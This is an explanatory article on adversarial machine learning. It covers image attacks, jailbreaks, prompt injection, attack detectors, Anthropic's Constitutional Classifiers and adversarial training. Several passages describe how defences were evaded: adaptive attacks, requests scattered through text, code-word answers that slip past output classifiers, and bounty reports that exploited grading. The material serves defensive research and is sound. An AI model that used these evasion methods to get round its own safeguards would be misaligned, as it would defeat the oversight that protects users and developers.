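# Training neural networks to recognise and resist attacks, and whether the training carries over to new attacks

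## Attacks, threat models and what counts as a new attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to defend those systems. An attacker can often succeed just by choosing the system's input, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels, a cleverly worded request or a sentence planted on a web page, and rarely needs to break into a computer. Two of the defences rely on training. A developer can train a separate network, called a detector, to flag attacks, or can train the system itself on attacked inputs paired with the behaviour wanted on them, which is called adversarial training. Both methods start from existing attacks. It is much harder to establish how far the protection extends to attacks that nobody had at training time, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a new attack.

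### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their illustration "ostrich". Random noise causes far fewer errors. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable to a person, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Alterations computed to fool that network brought its accuracy to zero at roughly a sixteenth of the noise's strength.

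A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a tutoring program might be trained never to write a pupil's essay, but a pupil could get one by asking for a play scene in which a teacher reads an essay aloud.

A prompt injection is an attack on the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from the user's task. Researchers can test for this harmlessly by planting an instruction to print a fixed phrase, such as "hacked", in a document and counting how often the model prints it instead of the answer the user wanted. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used this test in *The Attacker Moves Second* on StruQ, a defence that trains a language model to ignore planted instructions, and their attack succeeded in every case they tried.

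Research on attacks spread from image classifiers to agents in a little over a decade. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes an adversarial example in a single step. It required so little computation that it made adversarial training practical, and on handwritten digits this training cut a network's error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Many other defences failed soon after publication. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, reduced the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, but *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced new attacks that succeeded on every image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues,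 2017) strengthened adversarial training by recomputing a multi-step attack throughout training. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more published defences with attacks tailored to each. Researchers then applied the automatic methods that had worked on images to language models, but there the methods were slow and needed a lot of computation, and as late as 2025 skilled people routinely did better by trial and error. That year, Nasr and colleagues defeated 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the 12 had originally reported rates near zero. Attacks now also target agents, which are language models that operate browsers and other tools on a user's behalf. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026)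 tests them with pop-ups whose visible instructions hide the attacker's goal.

### Detecting, withstanding, searching

"Can training protect a system against attacks?" covers three tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

Detection means recognising an attack as it arrives. A detector sits in front of the model or behind it and flags an input, an output or a whole exchange. Most of the detectors Nasr and colleagues examined were small language classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. Detectors are easy to add because the model itself doesn't have to change. They also flag some ordinary traffic by mistake, and an operator who wants to miss fewer attacks usually has to accept more of these false alarms.

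Adversarial training has a different aim, which is to make the system behave correctly under attack. The correct behaviour depends on the system. An image classifier should give the right label, a language model should refuse the jailbreak, and an agent that comes across a planted instruction should carry on with its user's task. A model that refused every request would resist jailbreaks perfectly, so any claim of success also needs a figure for benign utility, meaning how well the defended system does its ordinary work when nobody attacks it.

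Developers can search for a system's weaknesses before an attacker does, which is called red-teaming whether people or programs do the attacking. In automatic red-teaming, the network being trained may be the attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a program that its researchers trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversary won 97% of its games after using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. People remain useful for this work. On a subset of the scenarios in the 2025 study of language models, an automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Developers can use the weaknesses they find to train a detector or the system itself. Failure to find a weakness proves little, because a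 better attacker may still find one.

### What the attacker may do

A threat model states what the attacker may change, what they know and how many attempts they get. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds the attacker's goal, since the maker of a malware filter may worry about malicious programs that pass as harmless and care little about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The paper also argues for stating a threat model even where no real attacker exists, because without one a claim that a defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

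Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they know the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where they can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule from cryptography known as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a key secret if it is easy to replace. Limits on the number of attempts matter more for deployed systems. In the 2026 web-agent benchmark, for instance, the stronger attacker may query the defended agent for up to 10 rounds and revise the pop-up each time, while the weaker one uses a single fixed page and knows nothing of the defence.

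What the attacker may change defines the perturbation set: all the altered versions of an input that the threat model permits. For images, researchers usually draw its boundary with a measure of distance. Take a grey picture of only three pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and write d₁, d₂ and d₃ for the changes to the pixels. Three measures are common:

- L∞ is the largest single change, max |dᵢ|.
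- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃²).
- L1 is the sum of the changes, |d₁| + |d₂| + |d₃|.

Suppose the original picture is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). One attacker changes every pixel a little, and another changes only the middle one.

| Altered picture | Changes | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| (0.2, 0.65, 0.9) | 0, +0.15, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

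A threat model with an L∞ limit of 0.1 permits the upper alteration and forbids the lower. An L2 limit of 0.16 does the opposite. The three-pixel picture is a point in three-dimensional space. The L∞ limit allows alterations within a cube around that point, the L2 limit within a ball, and the L1 limit within an octahedron. A cube and a ball of similar size overlap, but each has regions that the other lacks, so a network can be safe throughout one and still fail in part of the other.

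The differences are larger with real photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L∞ limit by pointing out that digital images often store only 256 levels of brightness per pixel, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one level. But small changes add up across many inputs. If a simple linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and the attacker shifts each input by ε in the worst direction, the model's output moves by ε × m × n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so shifting each by 0.007 moves the output by about 1,050 times the average weight, though no single pixel changes visibly.

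None of these measures matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledged when they adopted L2 and L∞. In some fields the change need not be small, because a malicious program may look quite different after alteration as long as it still does its damage. Text has no accepted counterpart to the L∞ limit. A threat model for a language model can specify where and how often the attacker can write, but it usually doesn't restrict the wording.

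### Five degrees of newness

An unseen attack is one that was absent from training, but it may differ from the training attacks by a little or a lot. Usage of the term varies. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) describes some work that tests a defence on stronger attacks than those in training, for example with a larger permitted change, and other work that calls any attack left out of training "unforeseen", whether or not it is stronger. Unseen attacks can be sorted into five degrees of difference, based on what has changed since training.

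At degree 1, the attacker runs the same algorithm for longer. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, against projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to raise the network's error, and pulls the picture back whenever it leaves the perturbation set. They trained with seven steps and an L∞ limit of 8 brightness levels out of 256. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, was 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

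At degree 2, the attack uses a different algorithm but stays within the same perturbation set. The same network kept 46.8% accuracy against an attack that used Carlini and Wagner's objective, although this attack was only half new because it still moved by PGD steps. By contrast, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on the one-step fast gradient sign method, with a large limit, learned to handle the narrow range of examples that method produces but showed no robustness to PGD within the same limit. How well robustness carried over depended on whether training had used the stronger or the weaker attack.

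At degree 3, either the perturbation set or the part of the input that the attacker controls changes. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on photographs of 100 kinds of object. They scored each network against several attacks, with 100 meaning roughly as accurate as a network trained against that attack. A network trained under an L∞ limit of 16 brightness levels scored 89.1 against L∞ attacks and 60.0 against L2 attacks, while a network with ordinary training scored 7.3 and 17.2 respectively. The equivalent for an agent would be to train on instructions planted in the text of emails and then encounter them in a pop-up window.

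Degree 4 is a different attack strategy, meaning a change in how the attack works rather than in its wording or exact pixels. Kang and colleagues held six attacks out of training. One was an L1 attack, which belongs to degree 3, and the other five warp the image, disturb its compressed form, or overlay it with computed fog, snow or patterned noise. The network trained on L∞ attacks averaged 37.5 across the six, while an ordinarily trained network averaged 14.0. In prompt injection, one strategy is to order the model to drop its task, and another is to present the attacker's request as a routine step in that task. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections contained no clear sign of an attempt to override the user, and that detectors could not have flagged them without raising many more false alarms on ordinary text.

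Degree 5 is the adaptive attack, designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack developed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and restricted only by the threat model. The attacker may use more steps, another algorithm or another strategy, so degree 5 describes the attacker's freedom more than the form of the attack. Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed test cases of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting with a search that repeatedly revised its attacks against the model.

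### Why "generalises to new attacks" is incomplete

When protection gained against one attack also holds against another, it is called robustness transfer. (Researchers also use "transfer" for a separate phenomenon, in which one attack works on several models.) The claim that a defence "generalises to new attacks" asserts robustness transfer without specifying the attacks, so it can't be judged true or false until the degree is given. The claim is nearly true of the CIFAR-10 network at degree 1, where thirteen more steps lowered accuracy by about four points, but false of Meta SecAlign at degree 5, regardless of how that model performs against fixed attacks.

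Results should also state what a score is being compared with. The network's score of 37.5 on the six held-out attacks is more than twice what ordinary training gives, but less than half of its score on the attack it was trained against. Kang and colleagues conclude that such defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That is a fair conclusion if the L∞ score was expected to carry over, though the network is still a better choice than an undefended one.

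A failure on a new attack does not always refute the defence. Carlini and colleagues insist that critics test a defence within its stated threat model. If its designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a larger change is useful to know about but does not disprove the claim. Failures at degrees 1 and 2 therefore always count, since the attack stays inside the perturbation set, while a failure at degree 3 may lie outside anything the designers claimed. Real attackers need not stay within the threat model, so a classifier can be as robust as its designers claimed and still fail in use. Designers of language models can excuse fewer failures this way, because a threat model that allows any wording already includes new attack strategies.

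## Training a network to detect attacks

### From labelled examples to a threshold

To build a detector, a developer collects and labels ordinary and attacked inputs, then trains a network to give the attacked ones higher scores. The developer then sets a threshold, and the system flags every input that scores above it. Attacked images are easy to produce. The developer takes an existing classifier, computes an adversarial example from each training picture, and trains a second network to tell the originals from the altered copies. Alternatively, the developer can retrain the classifier itself with an extra class, "adversarial". Other detectors take as input the classifier's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute, because an attack may leave clearer traces there than in the pixels.

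The threshold determines both the true positive rate, which is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the two rates separately, as Carlini and Wagner pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). A detector with 60% accuracy can be very useful if it never flags a clean input, but worthless if it flags a large share of them. They advised reporting at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

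### The test of ten detectors in 2017

Most detectors at the time had been tested only against attackers who were not trying to evade them. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The second knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. The third also has both.

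To attack with full knowledge, they merged the classifier and the detector into one function with eleven outputs for a ten-class problem. The eleventh output is the largest exactly when the detector flags the picture. An attacker who gets the merged function to return an incorrect label from the original ten has therefore fooled the classifier and escaped the detector in a single computation.

On handwritten digits, the detector with the extra class flagged 98.5% of attacks by the uninformed attacker, and the separate network flagged 98%. Both had trained on the same kind of attack, so only the pictures were new. The fully informed attacker beat both detectors every time. This required average L2 changes of 2.26 and 2.31, only about 10% and 13% more than the 2.05 needed against the undefended network. Hiding the detector's parameters barely helped. An attacker who trained a copy of the extra-class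 network on other data, and attacked the copy, still succeeded against the original 98% of the time.

The detectors did worse on CIFAR-10, the set of small colour pictures. There the two designs had to flag 40% of clean pictures to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker didn't know about them. A third detector, which took the classifier's activations as input, caught 99% of attacks made with older, simpler methods. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger algorithm, the best version they could train caught 81% of attacks and flagged 28% of clean pictures. A fully informed attacker evaded it with changes too small to see.

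Some detectors had learned a quirk of the data. One relied on a statistical difference between natural and attacked digits that looked large and consistent. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border of the picture, where the pixels in natural images are almost always pure black and the attacks had left faint specks. An attacker can avoid creating this difference by leaving the border unchanged, and it vanished on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such border.

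The detector that held up best ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and flagged pictures on which the answers disagreed. It still flagged 60% of the adversarial examples from the first informed attack. A reformulated attack then succeeded 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large, which were still invisible. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness. Detectors that were themselves neural networks were the least effective. Carlini and Wagner found this unsurprising, reasoning that an attacker who can fool one network can fool two.

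### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Poor design may not be the only reason the ten detectors failed. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack is not much easier than classifying the attacked picture correctly, at least with unlimited computing time. Researchers had commonly assumed that detection was easier, since a detector only has to flag that something is wrong.

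Let f be a classifier with a detector built in. Given a picture, f returns either a label or "reject". Take a picture x whose true label is y. We call f robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- f labels the unaltered picture correctly, so f(x) = y.
- For every altered picture within distance ε of x, f either returns y or rejects.

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. The distance can be L∞, L2 or any other measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going between two points through a third is never shorter than going directly.

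From f, Tramèr constructs a classifier g that always gives a label. It handles an incoming picture z as follows:

1. Run f on z. If f returns a label, return that label.
2. If f rejects z, search all the pictures within distance ε/2 of z for one that f accepts, and return the label f gives it. If there is none, guess.

Wherever f is robust at distance ε, g is robust at distance ε/2. To prove this, suppose that f is robust on x at distance ε, and let an attacker choose any z within ε/2 of x. Then f either accepts z or rejects it.

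Suppose f accepts z. Since z lies within ε of x, the only label f can return there is y, so g returns y.

Now suppose f rejects z, so that g starts searching. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and f accepts x. But g doesn't know which picture is x, and it may come upon some other accepted picture w first. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

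So w also lies within ε of x, where f must either return y or reject the input. Since f accepted w, it gave the label y, and g returns y. This argument applies to each picture separately, so the robust accuracy of g at ε/2 is at least as high as that of f at ε.

Suppose x is the three-pixel picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) from the previous section, distance is measured by L∞ and ε is 0.2. An attacker submits (0.3, 0.6, 0.8), which is 0.1 from x, and f rejects it. The search then covers every picture within 0.1 of the attacker's. The farthest of these from x, such as (0.4, 0.7, 0.7), are exactly 0.2 away, so the whole search stays inside the region where f makes no mistakes.

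The same relation holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, one can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any picture that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. If an attacker moves a picture by up to ε, the halfway point lies within ε/2 of both the original and the altered version. The robust classifier gives the halfway point the true label, so the detector will either reject the altered picture or label it correctly. However, the detector also rejects some clean pictures.

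The classifier g is impractical because it would have to search every picture in the region for each rejected input, which is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr used the theorem to check whether published claims were plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector in his survey wrongly flagged 20% of clean pictures and missed at most 19% of attacks, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of clean pictures. Even if these errors all affect different pictures, at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% of pictures remain safe at the claimed L2 distance of 4. The theorem then implies that a slow classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy at distance 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance.

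He ran the comparison for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. None of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested against a fixed set of attacks and taken the result as evidence about all attacks. Other researchers later broke several of the designs. Defences with mathematically proven accuracy fit the theorem much better. The best such classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ limit of 4 brightness levels, and a proven detector had 37% at 8 levels, which matches the theorem's factor of two almost exactly.

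The theorem doesn't show that any of the 12 claims is false, since one of them might be a real breakthrough. A fast detector might also exist for a task where the only robust classifier is slow. Tramèr doubts that allowing more computation would help much, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by lack of data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures and falls short only on new ones. He offers this as evidence but concedes that the question is open. The theorem covers only detectors that withstand every alteration within the limit, so detecting careless attackers remains feasible, as the 98% rates on handwritten digits showed.

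The theorem also needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual size measure for an adversarial patch, a sticker-like area that the attacker may fill freely, violates it, so the proof fails for patches. The theorem fits jailbreaks even less well, because a jailbreak is seldom a slightly altered copy of an innocent request with a known right answer, and the threat model usually permits any wording. The theorem therefore can't settle whether detectors for language models do better or worse than those for images.

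### Training a detector on attacks against itself

One response to the failures of 2017 was to apply adversarial training to the detector. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) left the classifier unchanged and trained the detector on clean pictures mixed with attacks designed to fool both networks. They recomputed these attacks against the current detector throughout training. The classifier therefore kept its accuracy on clean pictures, except on those the detector wrongly flagged.

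The attacks were variants of projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves in small steps, with an L∞ limit of 16 brightness levels. Simply adding together the goals of fooling each network can pull the attack in conflicting directions. One variant therefore targets only whichever network it has not yet fooled, and the second variant removes from each step against one network the part that would affect the other. Lapid and colleagues trained on the second variant and tested on both.

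Before this training, the detectors separated clean pictures from ordinary PGD attacks perfectly, but attacks on both networks succeeded 84% to 99% of the time, averaged across six detectors with the threshold set at 5% false positives. After training, the averages were between 0% and 2% on all three sets of pictures. The attack variant left out of training did only slightly better than the one included, succeeding an average of 2% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 1%. But the two variants are similar and stay within the same perturbation set, so this is robustness transfer at degree 2 only. Smaller alterations were harder to detect, and attacks under tighter limits succeeded up to 17% of the time.

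Tramèr's check gives reason for caution. For one of the CIFAR-10 detectors, Lapid and colleagues report 93.4% accuracy on clean pictures and no successful attacks at 5% false positives. That is roughly 88% robust accuracy at 16 levels, which implies that a slow classifier could reach 88% at 8 levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, trained without additional data, reached 79% at 4 levels and 59% at 10. Given the record of earlier detectors, stronger attacks would probably lower the detector's figure, though adversarially trained detectors may instead have been a large advance on the classifiers of 2022. Training also took substantially more computation than ordinary adversarial training, and to keep it manageable the researchers used only 50 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

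### Detectors built from written rules

A jailbreak of a language model succeeds only if the model produces the forbidden help, so a developer can train a detector to recognise that help rather than signs of tampering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers did this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a domain, and chose chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the domain. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions in a row, so a trick that works on one question is much less dangerous than one that works on nearly all.

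Training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for which kinds of content to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but not of how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Programs create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and a language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones. The classifiers also train on harmless material from other sources to learn what ordinary use looks like. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and regenerate the data.

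The first generation used two classifiers, both of them language models with further training. One examined the user's input. The other examined the answer while the model was still writing it, so it had to predict after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer would turn out harmful. Its training loss adds up the errors of all these predictions:

L = Σₜ error(y, pₜ) + λ × (ordinary text-prediction loss)

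Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, pₜ is the predicted probability of harm after token t, and λ is the weight of the last term. That term keeps the network from losing too much of its original skill. The system stops the answer as soon as pₜ crosses the threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of the key facts that an unguarded model tends to give, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded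 on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six even with all of their reports combined.

The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on rules that covered only chemical weapons and included many more categories of permitted content. These classifiers raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Classifiers trained the same way on rules for the prototype's broader domain refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the 0.38-point increase is small partly because the task was narrower.

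The improved version was tested automatically, rather than by human attackers, on 5,681 jailbreak attempts. These used techniques and disguises absent from the training augmentation. Some were entirely new, and some were designed to get past systems with classifiers. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the model with only its refusal training, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. This is good evidence that robustness transfers, at degree 4, to new disguises and some new strategies, but nobody had adjusted these attacks to the finished classifiers.

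Anthropic later qualified the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Its January 2026 post, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers produced one.

### Whole exchanges, cascades and probes

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for ways around the earlier design and found two. An attacker could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and have the model put it together. The input classifier missed this because it did not check the model's answer, which would have revealed the attack. The attacker could also have the model answer in agreed code words, which the output classifier could not recognise as harmful without the prompt.

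Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt as the answer is generated. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked when given the whole exchange. However, a fairly large model now had to read every answer as it was generated, which increased the safeguards' computation by 50%.

A two-stage cascade reduced the compute needed. A small classifier, about a third the size of the larger one, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because the small classifier refuses nothing itself. About 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier. If checking an exchange with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade uses about 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.10 for the second, or 0.43 in all. Newer models and a more efficient implementation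 accounted for the rest of a 5.4-fold reduction in compute compared with the single exchange classifier.

The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes thousands of activations for every token. A probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight, adds the products up and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

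Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe needs little extra computation because the protected model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

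Training a probe to follow an answer as it unfolds is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, standard training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by how strongly the probe's score there indicates harm. At the setting they used, the weight is proportional to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the score at token t. A token scoring −4 in a harmless opening then gets about 1,100 times less weight than a token scoring +3 in a later passage. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises confident false alarms, which suits a system where a single flag ends the answer. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger a refusal.

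In a test on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges from attackers whose work wasn't in the training data, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, slightly more than the larger separate classifier missed. These attackers may still have used strategies that were in the training data. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, because a probe and a separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

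The production system therefore runs a probe on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by paying people to attack them, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and the graders again required half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Because people attacked some systems far more than others, the main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attacker queries.

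| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attackers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Classifier compute (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

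The saving in compute is large and easy to verify. If the rebuilt first generation used about as much compute as the original, the production system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model. How much refusals improved depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for little of the drop.

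The ranking by robustness rests on very few vulnerabilities. If the production system and the rebuilt first generation were equally easy to break, their 14 vulnerabilities would tend to fall in proportion to the queries each received, and the production system would still end up with one or none about one time in seven. The evidence is firmer for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old design, chance would produce a gap that wide a little less than one time in twenty. This calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent and the campaigns as alike, but the campaigns differed somewhat. The systems protected different Claude models, and for the last two the organisers replaced half of the questions and gave the attackers practice material.

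The results for universal jailbreaks were similar. Four attacks on the rebuilt first generation got answers to all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. One attack did so on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it affects how to interpret the result for the production system, where participants also found no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours. The cascade had passed the same kind of test, over almost three times as many queries, even though it was vulnerable to universal jailbreaks. When a bounty programme turns up no universal jailbreak, that is evidence that one is hard to find for the people who took part, at the rewards offered.

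Some attacks succeeded for reasons unrelated to the classifiers' accuracy. In the 2025 programme, one apparent universal jailbreak worked because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. Many of the programme's best-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points because of their length.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

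A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but attacks may be rarer still. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 90 of them. At a flag rate of 0.05% it raises 5,000 flags in all:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary exchanges | 4,910 | 9,994,990 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

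Of the 5,000 flags, 90 (1.8%) are attacks. The other 4,910 are on ordinary requests, even though the detector wrongly flags only about one ordinary exchange in 2,000. At the 1% false positive rate that Carlini and Wagner proposed as a benchmark, the detector would raise about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be an attack. For half of the flags to be attacks, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms in 10 million exchanges.

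An operator can therefore refuse an answer because of one flag, since a mistaken refusal does limited harm, but one flag isn't enough reason to close an account. Repeated flags are stronger evidence of an attack. When Cunningham and colleagues counted their attackers' queries, they included only users whose refusal rate exceeded 5%, which is 100 times the rate on real traffic. A persistent attacker stands out by having a high refusal rate, though a chemist with legitimate questions may also have a slightly raised one.

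### Judging content or recognising an attack's form

The image detectors of 2017 looked for traces left by tampering, but Carlini and Wagner found no trace that an attacker had to leave. Harmful content seems to be a more reliable sign of an attack, because an attacker can change the wording of a jailbreak at will but still needs the model to output the dangerous information. The 2025 results are consistent with this. None of the successful attacks on the prototype used well-known universal jailbreaks with an openly stated harmful purpose, and the later classifiers blocked most disguises that were not in their training data.

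However, these results don't isolate the cause. The training data contained known jailbreak techniques as well as harmful content, and the developers trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, which is a feature of an attack's form rather than its content. Robustness also rose with the size of the classifier, the amount of data and the number of disguises in training. A cleaner experiment would train two detectors on the same exchanges, one to recognise jailbreak attempts and the other to recognise harmful content, and compare them on strategies that neither had seen.

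Attackers can also disguise content, as the code words showed, and a classifier must then recognise it in its disguised form. But the disguise also makes the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two such attacks, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. A content classifier therefore pushes attackers towards methods that make the model less useful to them. The wide gap between the two results suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

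The approach also works only if the content is harmful whoever asks for it. Detailed instructions for a weapon come close to that. But an email that an agent sends because of a prompt injection may read exactly like one its user wanted, differing only in who gave the instruction. A detector that examines only the email's content could not then tell them apart, so the advantage that content classifiers appear to have against jailbreaks does not necessarily extend to agents.

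## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training changes the system being protected instead of adding a detector. The developer attacks the current version, trains it to respond correctly to those attacks, and then attacks the new version. The procedure has an exact mathematical form for image classifiers, and methods for language models follow that form more loosely.

### The objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a network's average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has altered every input as harmfully as the threat model permits. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

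min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label.
- θ stands for all the network's weights.
- δ is the attacker's change to x, and S contains every change that the threat model permits.
- L is the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability.
- E is the average over the data.

In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, with the weights fixed. In the outer minimum, the defender adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these worst cases. If every δ is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

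A small inner maximum guarantees that no permitted change does much harm, whichever algorithm finds it. But nobody can search all of S for a real network, so developers instead run an attack and use the highest loss it reaches, which may be well below the true maximum. A weak attack can therefore make a vulnerable network look safe during training.

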